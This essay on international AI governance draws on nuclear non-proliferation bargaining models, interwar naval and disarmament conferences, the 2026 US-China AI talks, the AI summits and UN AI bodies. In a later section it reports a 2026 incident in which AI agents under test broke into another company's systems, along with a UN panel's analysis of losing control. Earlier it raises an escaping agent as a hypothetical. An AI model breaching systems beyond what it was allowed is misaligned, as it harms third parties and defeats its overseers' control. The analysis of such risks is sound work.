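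The strongest objection is that the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. The draft agreement uses an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Inspectors who began with at most 1,325 candidate sites would end up with tens of thousands, even if no country joined or left the agreement. The interwar naval treaties had no inspectors, but inspectors would not have faced this problem, because nobody found a way to fit a battleship's guns and armour into a destroyer.

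The draft agreement responds to this problem by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about the large clusters but likely miss small secret data centres. Inspectors could stop a forbidden method from spreading to the largest data centres by checking the programs that run on monitored chips, but they could not stop someone from using it in a secret one. This would slow cheating, but the limits would still weaken over time.

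Copied weights pose a different problem because a copy adds no chips or buildings for inspectors to count. They do not interfere with checks on new training runs, but they matter if somebody has already trained a model that is dangerous to use. According to the draft agreement, governments would then have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would probably be more invasive. Inspectors would have to search the smallest sites, where satellite images and power records are least useful.

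## Can two leading powers settle terms for everyone else?

The United States and China could start capping the largest AI training runs by themselves, but stricter limits would need the help of other countries. One way to get that help is through a two-power core, in which two leading states agree on terms and then bring in others by offering benefits, threatening penalties, or both. Britain and the United States did this in 1929, settling most of their dispute over cruisers before inviting France, Italy and Japan to London. The United States and the Soviet Union did it on a far larger scale with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which now covers all but a handful of countries. But that treaty let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, while most other members promised never to have any. In AI, the United States and China would have to limit themselves before they could ask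 much of other countries, and so far they have not agreed to do so.

### The bargain of 1968

In August 1967 American and Soviet delegates submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Under the final text, a member could keep nuclear weapons only if it had exploded one before 1 January 1967. Five countries had: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return they could obtain civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. The combined American and Soviet arsenals nevertheless kept growing until the mid-1980s.

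More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains, since many governments may never have wanted the bomb enough to pay for it.

### Payments, threats and exclusion

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the nuclear powers as a single founder that buys promises not to arm from the rest of the world. The other countries come in pairs of local rivals, such as Argentina and Brazil. A country gains z if it has nuclear weapons and its rival does not, and loses z in the opposite case. Weapons cost c, which is less than z. If both countries build them, neither gains influence over the other and each has wasted c. Whatever its rival does, a country is better off by z − c if it arms, so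 it gives up z − c by promising not to arm.

The founder can pay a country a for joining, impose a sanction d if it stays out, and impose a penalty s if inspectors catch it cheating after it has joined. A country will join if

a + d ≥ z − c.

It must also prefer honesty to cheating. A cheat escapes detection with probability q, and otherwise loses the payment and suffers the penalty. A member will therefore keep its promise if

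(1 − q)(a + s) ≥ z − c.

Suppose that a country loses 10 by giving up weapons and that the sanction for staying out is 4. The founder must then pay it 6 to join. A country caught cheating loses that payment and also faces a penalty. The penalty must be at least 6.5 to deter cheating if cheats escape one time in five, and 14 if they escape half the time. Harsher sanctions on outsiders let the founder pay members less, but cheats then have less to lose, so the penalty must rise by as much as the payment falls.

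The founder must also choose between one treaty for everybody and separate deals. Under a treaty with uniform terms, it must pay every member what the most reluctant one needs. With separate deals, it pays each country only that country's price but has to negotiate with each. In an invented example, ten countries have prices of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, every agreement costs 35 to negotiate, and the founder gains 120 from each country that gives up weapons. The table compares three ways of bringing in the eight countries with the lowest prices.

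| Method | Payments | Cost of negotiating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty for all eight | 640 | 35 | 675 |
| Eight separate deals | 360 | 280 | 640 |
| One treaty, with extra deals for four of the eight | 420 | 175 | 595 |

The founder gives up the least by offering every member 40 under the treaty and the four most reluctant members another 10 to 40 each under separate deals. It would have to give 125 to bring in the ninth country, which is worth only 120 to it, so it leaves out the last two. In Verdier's full model, the founder also punishes those two, because the threat of punishment reduces what it must give the others for their consent.

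Verdier sorts the real countries the same way. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and several others were at peace with their neighbours and wanted nuclear fuel for research, so the treaty gave them more than they needed. Sweden's prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that his country could build a bomb fairly quickly. He hoped a great-power agreement would spare him from deciding whether to build one, a decision that depended on whether West Germany got a bomb.

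Other countries needed further reasons to forgo nuclear weapons. The superpowers protected their European allies. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its forces in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Argentina and Brazil stayed out of it for decades.

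Willing and reluctant members are not always easy to tell apart. Bell and colleagues (2023), summarising historical research, list Sweden among the countries that American policy coerced or persuaded into giving up their programmes, while Verdier uses it as the model of a country that joined for the treaty's own benefits.

### How well the model fits

Verdier tested the model on how soon 157 countries ratified the treaty, which all but six eventually did. The figures show how much each factor changed the yearly rate at which countries still outside the treaty joined it.

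| Factor | Change in the rate of joining |
|---|---|
| Long-running military rivalry | 41% lower |
| Formal defence guarantee from a superpower | 71% higher |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, compared with other guarantees | 57% lower |
| Income per person well above average | 35% lower |
| Population well above average | 23% lower |
| The years 1977 to 1991 | About 50% lower |

As the model predicts, countries with dangerous rivals joined more slowly, and so did larger and richer countries, which could more easily afford a bomb. Countries under a superpower's protection joined sooner, except for members of the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries. Verdier has no ready explanation for why they were slow to join. None of the results on rivalry and protection was statistically significant until Verdier separated the Rio Pact countries from the rest.

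NATO members had American security guarantees for years before the treaty existed, so they may have signed early because they already had little use for a bomb, rather than because Washington rewarded or pressed them. Joining also did not ensure compliance, since Iraq and Libya ratified the treaty and then cheated.

The result for 1977 to 1991 is the most useful one for AI. Until 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union controlled almost all the supply of nuclear fuel, so they could insist that buyers accept inspections whether or not they had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the two countries formed a wider group of suppliers to control exports. The group soon divided. The United States, Canada and Australia had most of the uranium, but France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to sell plants for processing it. The group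 did not meet for thirteen years. During that time South Africa, which had not joined the treaty, built a bomb, and four members of the treaty began secret weapons programmes.

The suppliers resumed cooperation after the Gulf War of 1991 exposed Iraq's programme, and more countries then joined the treaty. The Cold War ended at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which mattered more. But the earlier breakdown suggests that two superpowers could not enforce their terms on others once they lost control of the supplies.

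### Why the superpowers worked together

Because Verdier treats the founders as one player, the model cannot explain why two enemies cooperated. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the first countries to follow the superpowers in getting nuclear weapons disrupted the superpowers' alliances. For example, France became much harder for Washington to direct, and China became much harder for Moscow to direct. Both superpowers therefore had a reason to stop their allies from getting the bomb, even if an ally's bomb would have strengthened their side.

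Coe and Vaynman argue that widespread restraint requires the superpowers to collude in coercing some countries. They can manage this only if most other countries comply willingly, under a bargain that suits those countries. Suppose that there are 190 countries, that coercing one takes the superpowers 5 units of effort, and that they will put in no more than 100 units. If nine in ten countries comply willingly, 19 are left, and coercing them all takes 95 units. If only half comply, 95 countries are left, and coercing them all takes 475 units. Both superpowers have to take part, because a country under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other for help.

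The evidence for this theory comes from the negotiation and enforcement of the treaty, and from a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, a conclusion earlier studies had not reached.

### The countries that stayed outside

Four nuclear-armed countries are now outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. All four have had bitter rivals nearby, which fits Verdier's prediction about who would refuse.

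The prediction that the founders would punish them fits the evidence less well. President Carter exempted India from sanctions. President Reagan's administration kept up military aid to Pakistan because it needed Pakistan as a partner against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and the aid continued until 1990. Bell and colleagues recount that the United States made deals with Israel and Pakistan to keep their arsenals out of public view. The United States wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but it gave way when that goal conflicted with something it wanted more.

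The treaty survived these failures because countries such as Sweden and Japan still had reason to go without a bomb even if India or Israel had one. Outsiders might do more damage to an AI agreement. If its purpose were to delay a system that could endanger everyone, a single outsider that built the system would defeat it. An agreement meant only to keep dangerous tools rare might still work with four countries outside it.

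Countries that accept special terms have to trust that those terms will last. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 and gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, after the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A government considering a similar offer on AI may ask for something the other side cannot easily take back.

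### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since at least May 2024, when they met in Geneva. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes that meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little more followed until 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

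During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They held the first round in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

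Trump and Xi then met in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what is known about the results comes from each government's description, not from a text both signed.

| Meeting | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | The leaders agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, on the term "super intelligence", and on a Super Intelligence Dialogue that would meet by November | The two sides can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI |
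| Shenzhen, November | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

The White House's account of the September meeting is reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) summarises the Chinese account. The two accounts are compatible, but the American one contains more that could be checked later.

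The incident channel is the most concrete result. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has said that each side could use it to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a company's test and attacked computers in the other country, but it does not require either government to prevent the escape.

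It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held its own session in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a 10 November speech in which Bessent said the Shenzhen summit itself would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

After the summit, Bessent spoke instead about the understanding on military decisions, and described it in two ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general orders an attack and drones choose the targets, the attack satisfies the second version but arguably not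 the first.

None of these understandings limits what either country may develop. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In 1929 Britain and the United States had nearly agreed on numbers of ships before they invited anyone else, whereas Washington and Beijing have not begun to discuss numerical limits on AI, at least in public.

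### How a US–China core might work

The draft agreement of November 2025 would start with the United States and China, while Finke's version would start with China and all of NATO. The choice affects who controls the supply of advanced chips, whose production depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Of these three, only the Netherlands is in NATO. The United States and China cannot dictate to these suppliers as the superpowers once did to buyers of nuclear fuel, so they would need the suppliers' cooperation early. Otherwise Taiwan or the Netherlands might do what France and West Germany did after 1977.

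Verdier's model suggests how the two leading powers might approach other countries. Most countries have no developer near the frontier and would lose little from a cap on very large training runs. Reliable access to good models and to chips for ordinary use might be enough to get them to agree, as nuclear fuel for research was for Senegal.

Countries with capable developers or large data centres, such as France, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, would give up more and would probably want terms of their own. France might ask for a guarantee that its companies could use American and Chinese models on equal terms. Saudi Arabia, which has spent heavily on data centres, might ask for enough permitted work to keep them in use. The main threat against a country that still refused would be to cut off its supply of chips.

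Uniform terms would reduce negotiation but could be very expensive for the founders. If France would join only in return for 50,000 advanced chips, a single treaty might have to offer 50,000 to every country, including those that would have signed without any. Inspectors would also have to keep track of chips in many more places.

Terms for leaving a treaty matter as much as terms for joining. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, produced plutonium while it was a member, and then withdrew under this clause. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

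The same thing could happen faster in AI. A country that received 10,000 advanced chips as its reward for joining could leave three months later and complete a training run of 10^25 operations within another month. To prevent this, the two founders might prefer to rent out computing power from data centres they controlled, so that a country would lose access to the chips if it left. A longer notice period would also help, but only if inspectors could stay until it ended.

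Such terms would constrain the two founders, the United States and China, much less. Both have large data centres and their own developers, and neither could confiscate the other's chips. If one left, the other would probably have to leave as well, and then no one would be left to enforce the terms on the countries that had joined.

### Would the two want a limit?

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep other countries from having nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty required them to give up almost none of their own. The American and Chinese governments probably share a similar interest in keeping the most powerful AI models away from terrorists and hostile neighbours, and an agreement on that alone might look much like the treaty. But a cap on frontier training would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. The treaty is therefore better evidence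 that two powers can bring other countries into an agreement than that they would accept limits on themselves.

Both sides currently seem to think they can win. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the Chinese are probably "many years behind" in chips, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on chips for China, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators believe that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead, and they expect further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. One of the two governments may be wrong, but neither has much reason to accept a limit while it expects to win. In 1921, by contrast, British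 ministers feared that they would lose a race with the United States.

An incident could change this, or fast progress could frighten both governments at once. The superpowers also began cooperating on nuclear weapons only after they saw the trouble caused when other countries acquired them.

### Allies, followers and a third power

Other countries might reject terms that the United States and China had agreed on. India has long objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep weapons forbidden to everyone else, and it might object for the same reason to an agreement that left the two leaders with the best models. Others would probably welcome a limit, since 21 governments, without American or Chinese support, called for mandatory testing of frontier models in September 2026. They might still resent having no say in the terms.

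The two leaders are currently competing for the same followers. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai. A follower that can get models from one leader when the other refuses is in a strong position, so the two would have to stop competing before their threats were believable. By Coe and Vaynman's argument, they would not have the resources to coerce all these countries if most did not find the terms attractive.

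A third power could also catch up. The American and Soviet arrangement suited a world with two superpowers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that a nuclear race among the United States, China and Russia would undermine the whole system. Three rivals are harder to satisfy than two, as the naval powers found in 1934. In AI, the third power might be a country that bought enough chips, started from published models and hired good researchers. The two leaders' control of chips would therefore matter more than their lead in models.

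If a third country reached the frontier, the first two would have to decide whether to treat it as a founder. Doing so would bring the new developer under the limits, but would also show other countries that they could win better terms by building first and negotiating afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers no such reward, because a country that exploded its first bomb after 1966 cannot join as a nuclear power. India, which exploded its first in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons, and has stayed outside.

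## Should talks be open to all states or only to the leading ones?

If the United States and China agreed on limits for AI, other governments could fairly complain that nobody had consulted them. Inviting everyone from the start would address that complaint but might make agreement much slower. Governments tried both methods between the wars. Five of them negotiated the Washington naval treaty among themselves, and about sixty later attended a general disarmament conference that ended without a treaty.

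### The nine states at Washington

The Americans invited governments to the Washington conference according to the subject under discussion. Nine attended, but China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal joined only the talks on the Far East, not the naval negotiations. China was the main subject of the Far East talks, the Netherlands ruled the East Indies, Portugal held Macau, and Belgium had investments in China. All nine governments signed a separate treaty promising to respect China's independence and to let every country trade there on equal terms.

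President Harding and Hughes also kept the talks outside the League of Nations, which the United States had not joined. Michael Neiberg, a historian at the U.S. Army War College, writes in War Room (2020) that the White House distrusted the League so much that it returned the League's letters unopened. Republican leaders wanted the great powers to settle matters among themselves, partly because only those powers spent enough on weapons for limits to matter.

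The League's Council took the opposite view when it began planning a general disarmament conference in 1925. In *The Chargé in Switzerland (Winslow) to the Secretary of State*, the American diplomat Winslow (1925) forwarded the letter inviting the United States to help prepare the conference. The Council argued that disarmament could hardly succeed unless governments considered it "in its entirety and with the co-operation of all nations".

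France used a similar argument in 1927 to refuse President Coolidge's five-power talks on smaller warships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the French government replied that these ships mattered to many countries, so a deal among five would violate the equality of states and probably be unwelcome to those left out. The argument had some merit, since at least twelve countries could build submarines. It also suited France, because a larger and slower conference would delay limits that France did not want.

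### The League's disarmament conference

The League invited only some countries to its Preparatory Commission. Hansard (1926) lists 19 members that December. By the last session there were 32, of which 27 attended, according to the commission's report in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932). The commission first met in May 1926 and finished in December 1930, while the Washington conference had taken less than three months.

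Much of the delay arose because the commission had to cover armies, navies, air forces and military budgets, and began by asking what counted as an armament. Battleships were easy to identify, but it was harder to decide whether police counted as soldiers. The final draft counted police, customs officials and forest guards as military personnel if they had the training and equipment to fight without further preparation. On land weapons, the members voted sixteen to three, with six abstentions, to limit each country's spending, but split nine to nine, with seven abstentions, on whether to limit the weapons directly.

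The Soviet Union proposed that all countries disarm completely in the immediate future. After the commission rejected this, the Soviet delegates suggested that countries reduce their forces by fixed percentages. The other delegates preferred to continue with a text based on British and French drafts.

On naval limits, the large commission depended on talks among a few leading powers. It suspended its work in 1929, largely because the main naval powers could not agree on how to limit ships. It resumed after they reached a settlement in London the following year, and built on their method. Its draft also repeated the Washington limits on the size and guns of capital ships, though only as illustrations.

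The draft left blank nearly all the figures that governments would find hard to accept. Its tables listed countries A, B, C and D with no numbers beside them.

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 to fill in those tables. By early March, twenty delegations, including those of Haiti and the Hejaz, had submitted proposals of their own. League officials needed 27 pages to match them to the draft in the *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932). The main proposals were:

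- France wanted to place bombers and other powerful weapons at the League's disposal and create an international force.
- President Hoover proposed abolishing tanks, bombers and chemical weapons, and cutting the number of battleships by a third.
- Britain's draft of 1933 finally put numbers in the tables, including 200,000 soldiers at home for each of France, Germany, Italy and Poland.

### Why the conference failed

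The central dispute was between France and Germany. The 1919 peace treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men, and the German government demanded the same rights as other states. France would not give up its military lead without a firm promise of help against a German attack, which Britain and the United States would not make. France and Germany could have deadlocked just as easily in two-party talks, as France and Italy had over naval parity in 1929.

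Germany stopped attending the General Disarmament Conference in 1932. It returned in December, after Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted in principle its claim to equality. On this question too, a few governments negotiated apart from the rest. Hitler came to power the following month and withdrew Germany for good in October 1933. Arthur Henderson, the conference's president, wrote to President Roosevelt the next year that "a series of unfortunate events" had hampered the conference from the start (Henderson, in *The President of the General Disarmament Conference (Henderson) to President Roosevelt*). The delegates adjourned in 1934 without a treaty.

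The large number of participants therefore probably did not cause the failure, but it may have contributed by delaying the conference. A conference in 1927 would have dealt with a German government much easier to satisfy than Hitler's. But the commission could not have finished quickly while France and Germany disagreed about the basic terms, and a smaller commission would still have had to decide what to do about the forest guards.

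An AI agreement could face either kind of problem. A cap on the largest training runs would be more like the limit on battleships. Rules on every military use of AI would be more like the limits on armies, because the same software can plan deliveries or choose targets.

### The AI summits

Britain held the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Each of the four so far has ended with a voluntary statement.

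| Summit | Governments that endorsed the main statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

Britain also refused to sign in Paris, complaining that the statement was too vague about global governance and national security. The American government thought Europeans were too eager to regulate. At Seoul, sixteen companies separately promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. One was the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, although China had not signed the ministers' statement.

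More governments endorsed the later statements, partly because the subject had widened. Bletchley concentrated on the dangers of frontier models, while New Delhi gave more attention to development and access, which concern far more countries. None of the statements required governments to limit anything, so the growing number of endorsements is weak evidence that governments are moving towards a treaty. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

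### United Nations bodies and smaller groups

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of two AI bodies the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, is open to all governments. The United Nations (2026) describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Participants called for more help with computing power, data and skills in developing countries. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

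A meeting of 163 delegations may involve fewer than 163 separate positions. In Geneva, a Swiss minister spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Blocs reduce the number of bargainers, but a negotiator who has just settled a position among 134 governments cannot easily change it at short notice.

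The other UN body, a scientific panel of 40 experts, published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel observed that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late for governments to act on it (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Oweke argues that such a panel needs to take account of political realities while staying scientifically independent, and that similar bodies have lost authority when they failed to do both.

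China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of China and 28 other countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African countries. The United States did not sign, nor did many of the visitors to that week's AI conference in Shanghai, which drew officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

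Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By November, when China ratified the agreement, its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). The ministry wants the organisation to focus on practical cooperation and building skills in poorer countries.

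In 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. National institutes that test AI models formed a network in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as its first members. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the network.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Any government; 163 sent delegations | Holds discussions; the chairs publish a summary |
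| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Publishes assessments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Promotes cooperation and training |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Issues voluntary guidance |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at first | Develops and compares tests |

None of these bodies can stop a company from training a model. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi but have otherwise mostly built separate groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the summer 2026 meetings. The two governments' dialogue on AI is smaller than any forum in the table.

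### The case for small groups

*Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order* (Dee, 2024) reviews the arguments for "minilateral" talks, which include only the countries needed to make a real difference to a problem. Such talks are usually quicker and cheaper, with fewer procedures, and an unwilling country outside cannot block them.

Talks among only the leading states make it easier to be candid. Kato could discuss giving up a battleship in private at Hughes's house, but in front of sixty delegations and the press he would have had to defend the 70 percent ratio for newspaper readers in Tokyo.

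Small groups can also leave out governments that would give up nothing under an agreement, such as those with no large data centres. Dee notes that realists in international relations expect great powers to avoid any body in which a majority could commit them to expensive action. The American government is very unlikely to let 163 delegations vote on how much computing power American companies may use.

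### Legitimacy and early warning

A small group may lack legitimacy, meaning that other countries do not accept its right to make rules. Smaller and poorer countries are the most likely to be left out. If several groups form at once, they may adopt conflicting rules and weaken the institutions to which all countries belong.

The resentment of excluded states matters more when the small group needs their help. In 1922 the five powers needed almost nothing from Brazil, so Brazilian resentment had little effect on the treaty. An AI agreement would need help from the chipmaking countries and from any country with large data centres, and a government that felt insulted could refuse to admit inspectors. Some resentment is likely even if every state is invited, since a country that attends talks and loses the argument may be just as unhappy as one that was not invited.

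Countries outside the leading group may also notice dangers that its members miss or prefer not to disclose. The first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, described in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examines an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them do so. It warned that a failure in one organisation could spread across borders. Governments with no AI developers of their own could read this analysis rather than rely on Washington's account.

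But the panel published in September, after the incident. Institutes that test models for governments can sometimes find a dangerous ability before a company releases the model, so the earliest warnings may come from small groups with access to unreleased systems. An open body is more useful for passing these warnings on.

### Letting others join later

A small group of states could agree on terms and then open them to all states. Dee studied how small groups of countries dealt with nuclear weapons issues between 1970 and 2020, both inside and outside larger institutions. Dee found that a small group is more likely to help the larger institution if it is willing to bring its ideas back to that institution and the other members consider the group legitimate.

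In 1930 the naval powers sent the results of their London conference to the League of Nations. Other countries could copy the method of limiting ships, but the results could not supply a tonnage for each country. Experts meeting in Rome in 1924 had already found it hard to set those tonnages.

A uniform cap on AI training runs would avoid this problem, as the 1936 limits on individual ships did. But the founders would also have to give newcomers some influence over later changes. Otherwise, joining would mean accepting whatever the founders decided.

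A draft article among the League of Nations disarmament papers offers one way to share that influence. Decisions at meetings about disputes would have required the agreement of seven named powers and a majority of the other governments present, not counting the parties to the dispute. In a meeting of sixty with no disputants, a proposal would have needed all seven powers and at least 27 of the other 53 governments. The great powers could not have been outvoted, but they would have needed support from other governments. For AI, the named powers might be the United States, China and the main chip suppliers, though each additional veto would make the cap harder to update.

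### The ban on cluster munitions

Countries can also write a treaty without the leading powers, as some did for cluster munitions. These are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives, some of which don't explode on landing and kill civilians later. Governments had tried to restrict them in UN talks where any country could block a decision. In 2007 a group of frustrated governments began separate negotiations, known as the Oslo process.

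Wan and colleagues identify four features of its design. The participants committed to a common goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no country had a veto, and included campaign groups as well as governments. They finished a treaty in 2008, and Wan and colleagues count 111 states that have signed it. Anyone who shared the goal could take part, so the talks were open to most countries without giving the least willing ones control.

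The United States, Russia and China did not sign the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. Wan and colleagues nevertheless think the treaty has damaged the reputations of countries that use these weapons, and they recommend a similar process for autonomous weapons. The members' promises have some value whatever Russia does, because a country that never fires cluster munitions leaves no unexploded ones behind to injure civilians.

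A cap on AI training would depend much more on the leading states. If the 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 adopted a cap by themselves, American and Chinese companies could keep training as before.

Such a coalition would have some leverage. The European Union controls access to its market, and the Netherlands, which published the September statement, could refuse to export advanced lithography machines to countries that rejected the cap. But the machines contain American parts, which the United States could withhold in retaliation. A treaty without the United States might therefore put pressure on Chinese chipmakers more easily than on American AI companies, and China would have little reason to join on those terms.
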